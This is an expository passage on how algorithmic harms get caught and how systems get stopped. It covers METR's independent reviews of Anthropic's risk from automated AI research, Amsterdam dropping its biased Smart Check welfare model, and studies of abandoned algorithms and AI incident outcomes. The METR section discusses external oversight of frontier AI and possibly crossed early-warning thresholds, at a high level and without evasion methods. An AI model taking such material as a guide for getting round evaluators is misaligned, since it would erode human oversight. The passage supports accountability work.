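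METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested such terms three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

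METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the risk report could hardly have made that case.

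Both assessments concerned the automation of AI research, not harms such as wrongful rejections or false debts. Evaluators with similar access could look for ordinary harms in a company's logs, including ones that users don't recognise, but only if their agreement covered that work. The method is expensive and depends on a few specialists and the company's continued consent. Evaluators also see only the company's records, so they can't directly observe what happens in its customers' lives.

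### A review that stopped a system

Formal reviews sometimes work, as one did for Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model the city wanted to use to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* followed the project with the city's cooperation and published their investigation in June 2025.

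The developers left characteristics such as nationality and gender out of the model, but Amsterdam tested it for bias anyway. The city found that an early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and the difference shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, and bias appeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also did no better than the caseworkers. The city dropped it that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants.

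Amsterdam had defined what counted as a harmful error, measured those errors before and during the pilot, and compared the model with the people it would replace. The results went to an official who could stop the project. If the city had relied on the earlier test alone, it would have approved the model. Opposition may have helped too, since a council that represents welfare recipients had argued against the project. But caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and dropping the model did not address any bias in their choices. The city was also willing to lose half a million euros, but it did not yet depend on the system, and switching off one that has run for years is much harder.

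### What makes organisations stop

Of the 40 algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place by the time they wrote. Most of the owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, usually after outside pressure. Oregon, for example, decided to stop using a tool for screening child abuse reports after a US senator began asking questions and two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a similar tool.

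Owners dropped consumer products faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users can post its bad answers within minutes, and its owner can switch it off without disrupting much else. When courts ruled against algorithms for allocating care, officials had to train human assessors and set up a new process. Public criticism also worked better than private conversation. Court cases could defeat an uncooperative owner, but they took years.

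Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose their cases. They needed enough public documents to construct a timeline, so they were more likely to include campaigns that attracted reporters, and they would have missed a system that a company quietly dropped after an internal warning. The effect of publicity is plausible, but the study can't measure its size.

A much broader collection suggests that organisations rarely withdraw a product or feature after an incident. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of incidents and withdrew a product or feature in 4%. Compensation came up in only 6%. The model's labels for these actions matched human labels 87% of the time, so the small percentages are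 the least certain. News reports may also miss changes that companies don't announce.

Organisations that stop using an algorithm usually don't review the decisions it has already made. Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that employers had reconsidered résumés their abandoned software had rejected. British exam boards were an exception in 2020. After students protested against grades that an algorithm had adjusted, the boards withdrew them all and used teachers' assessments instead. Every student had received a grade and knew which one the teacher had expected, so the boards didn't have to search for the people the algorithm had harmed.
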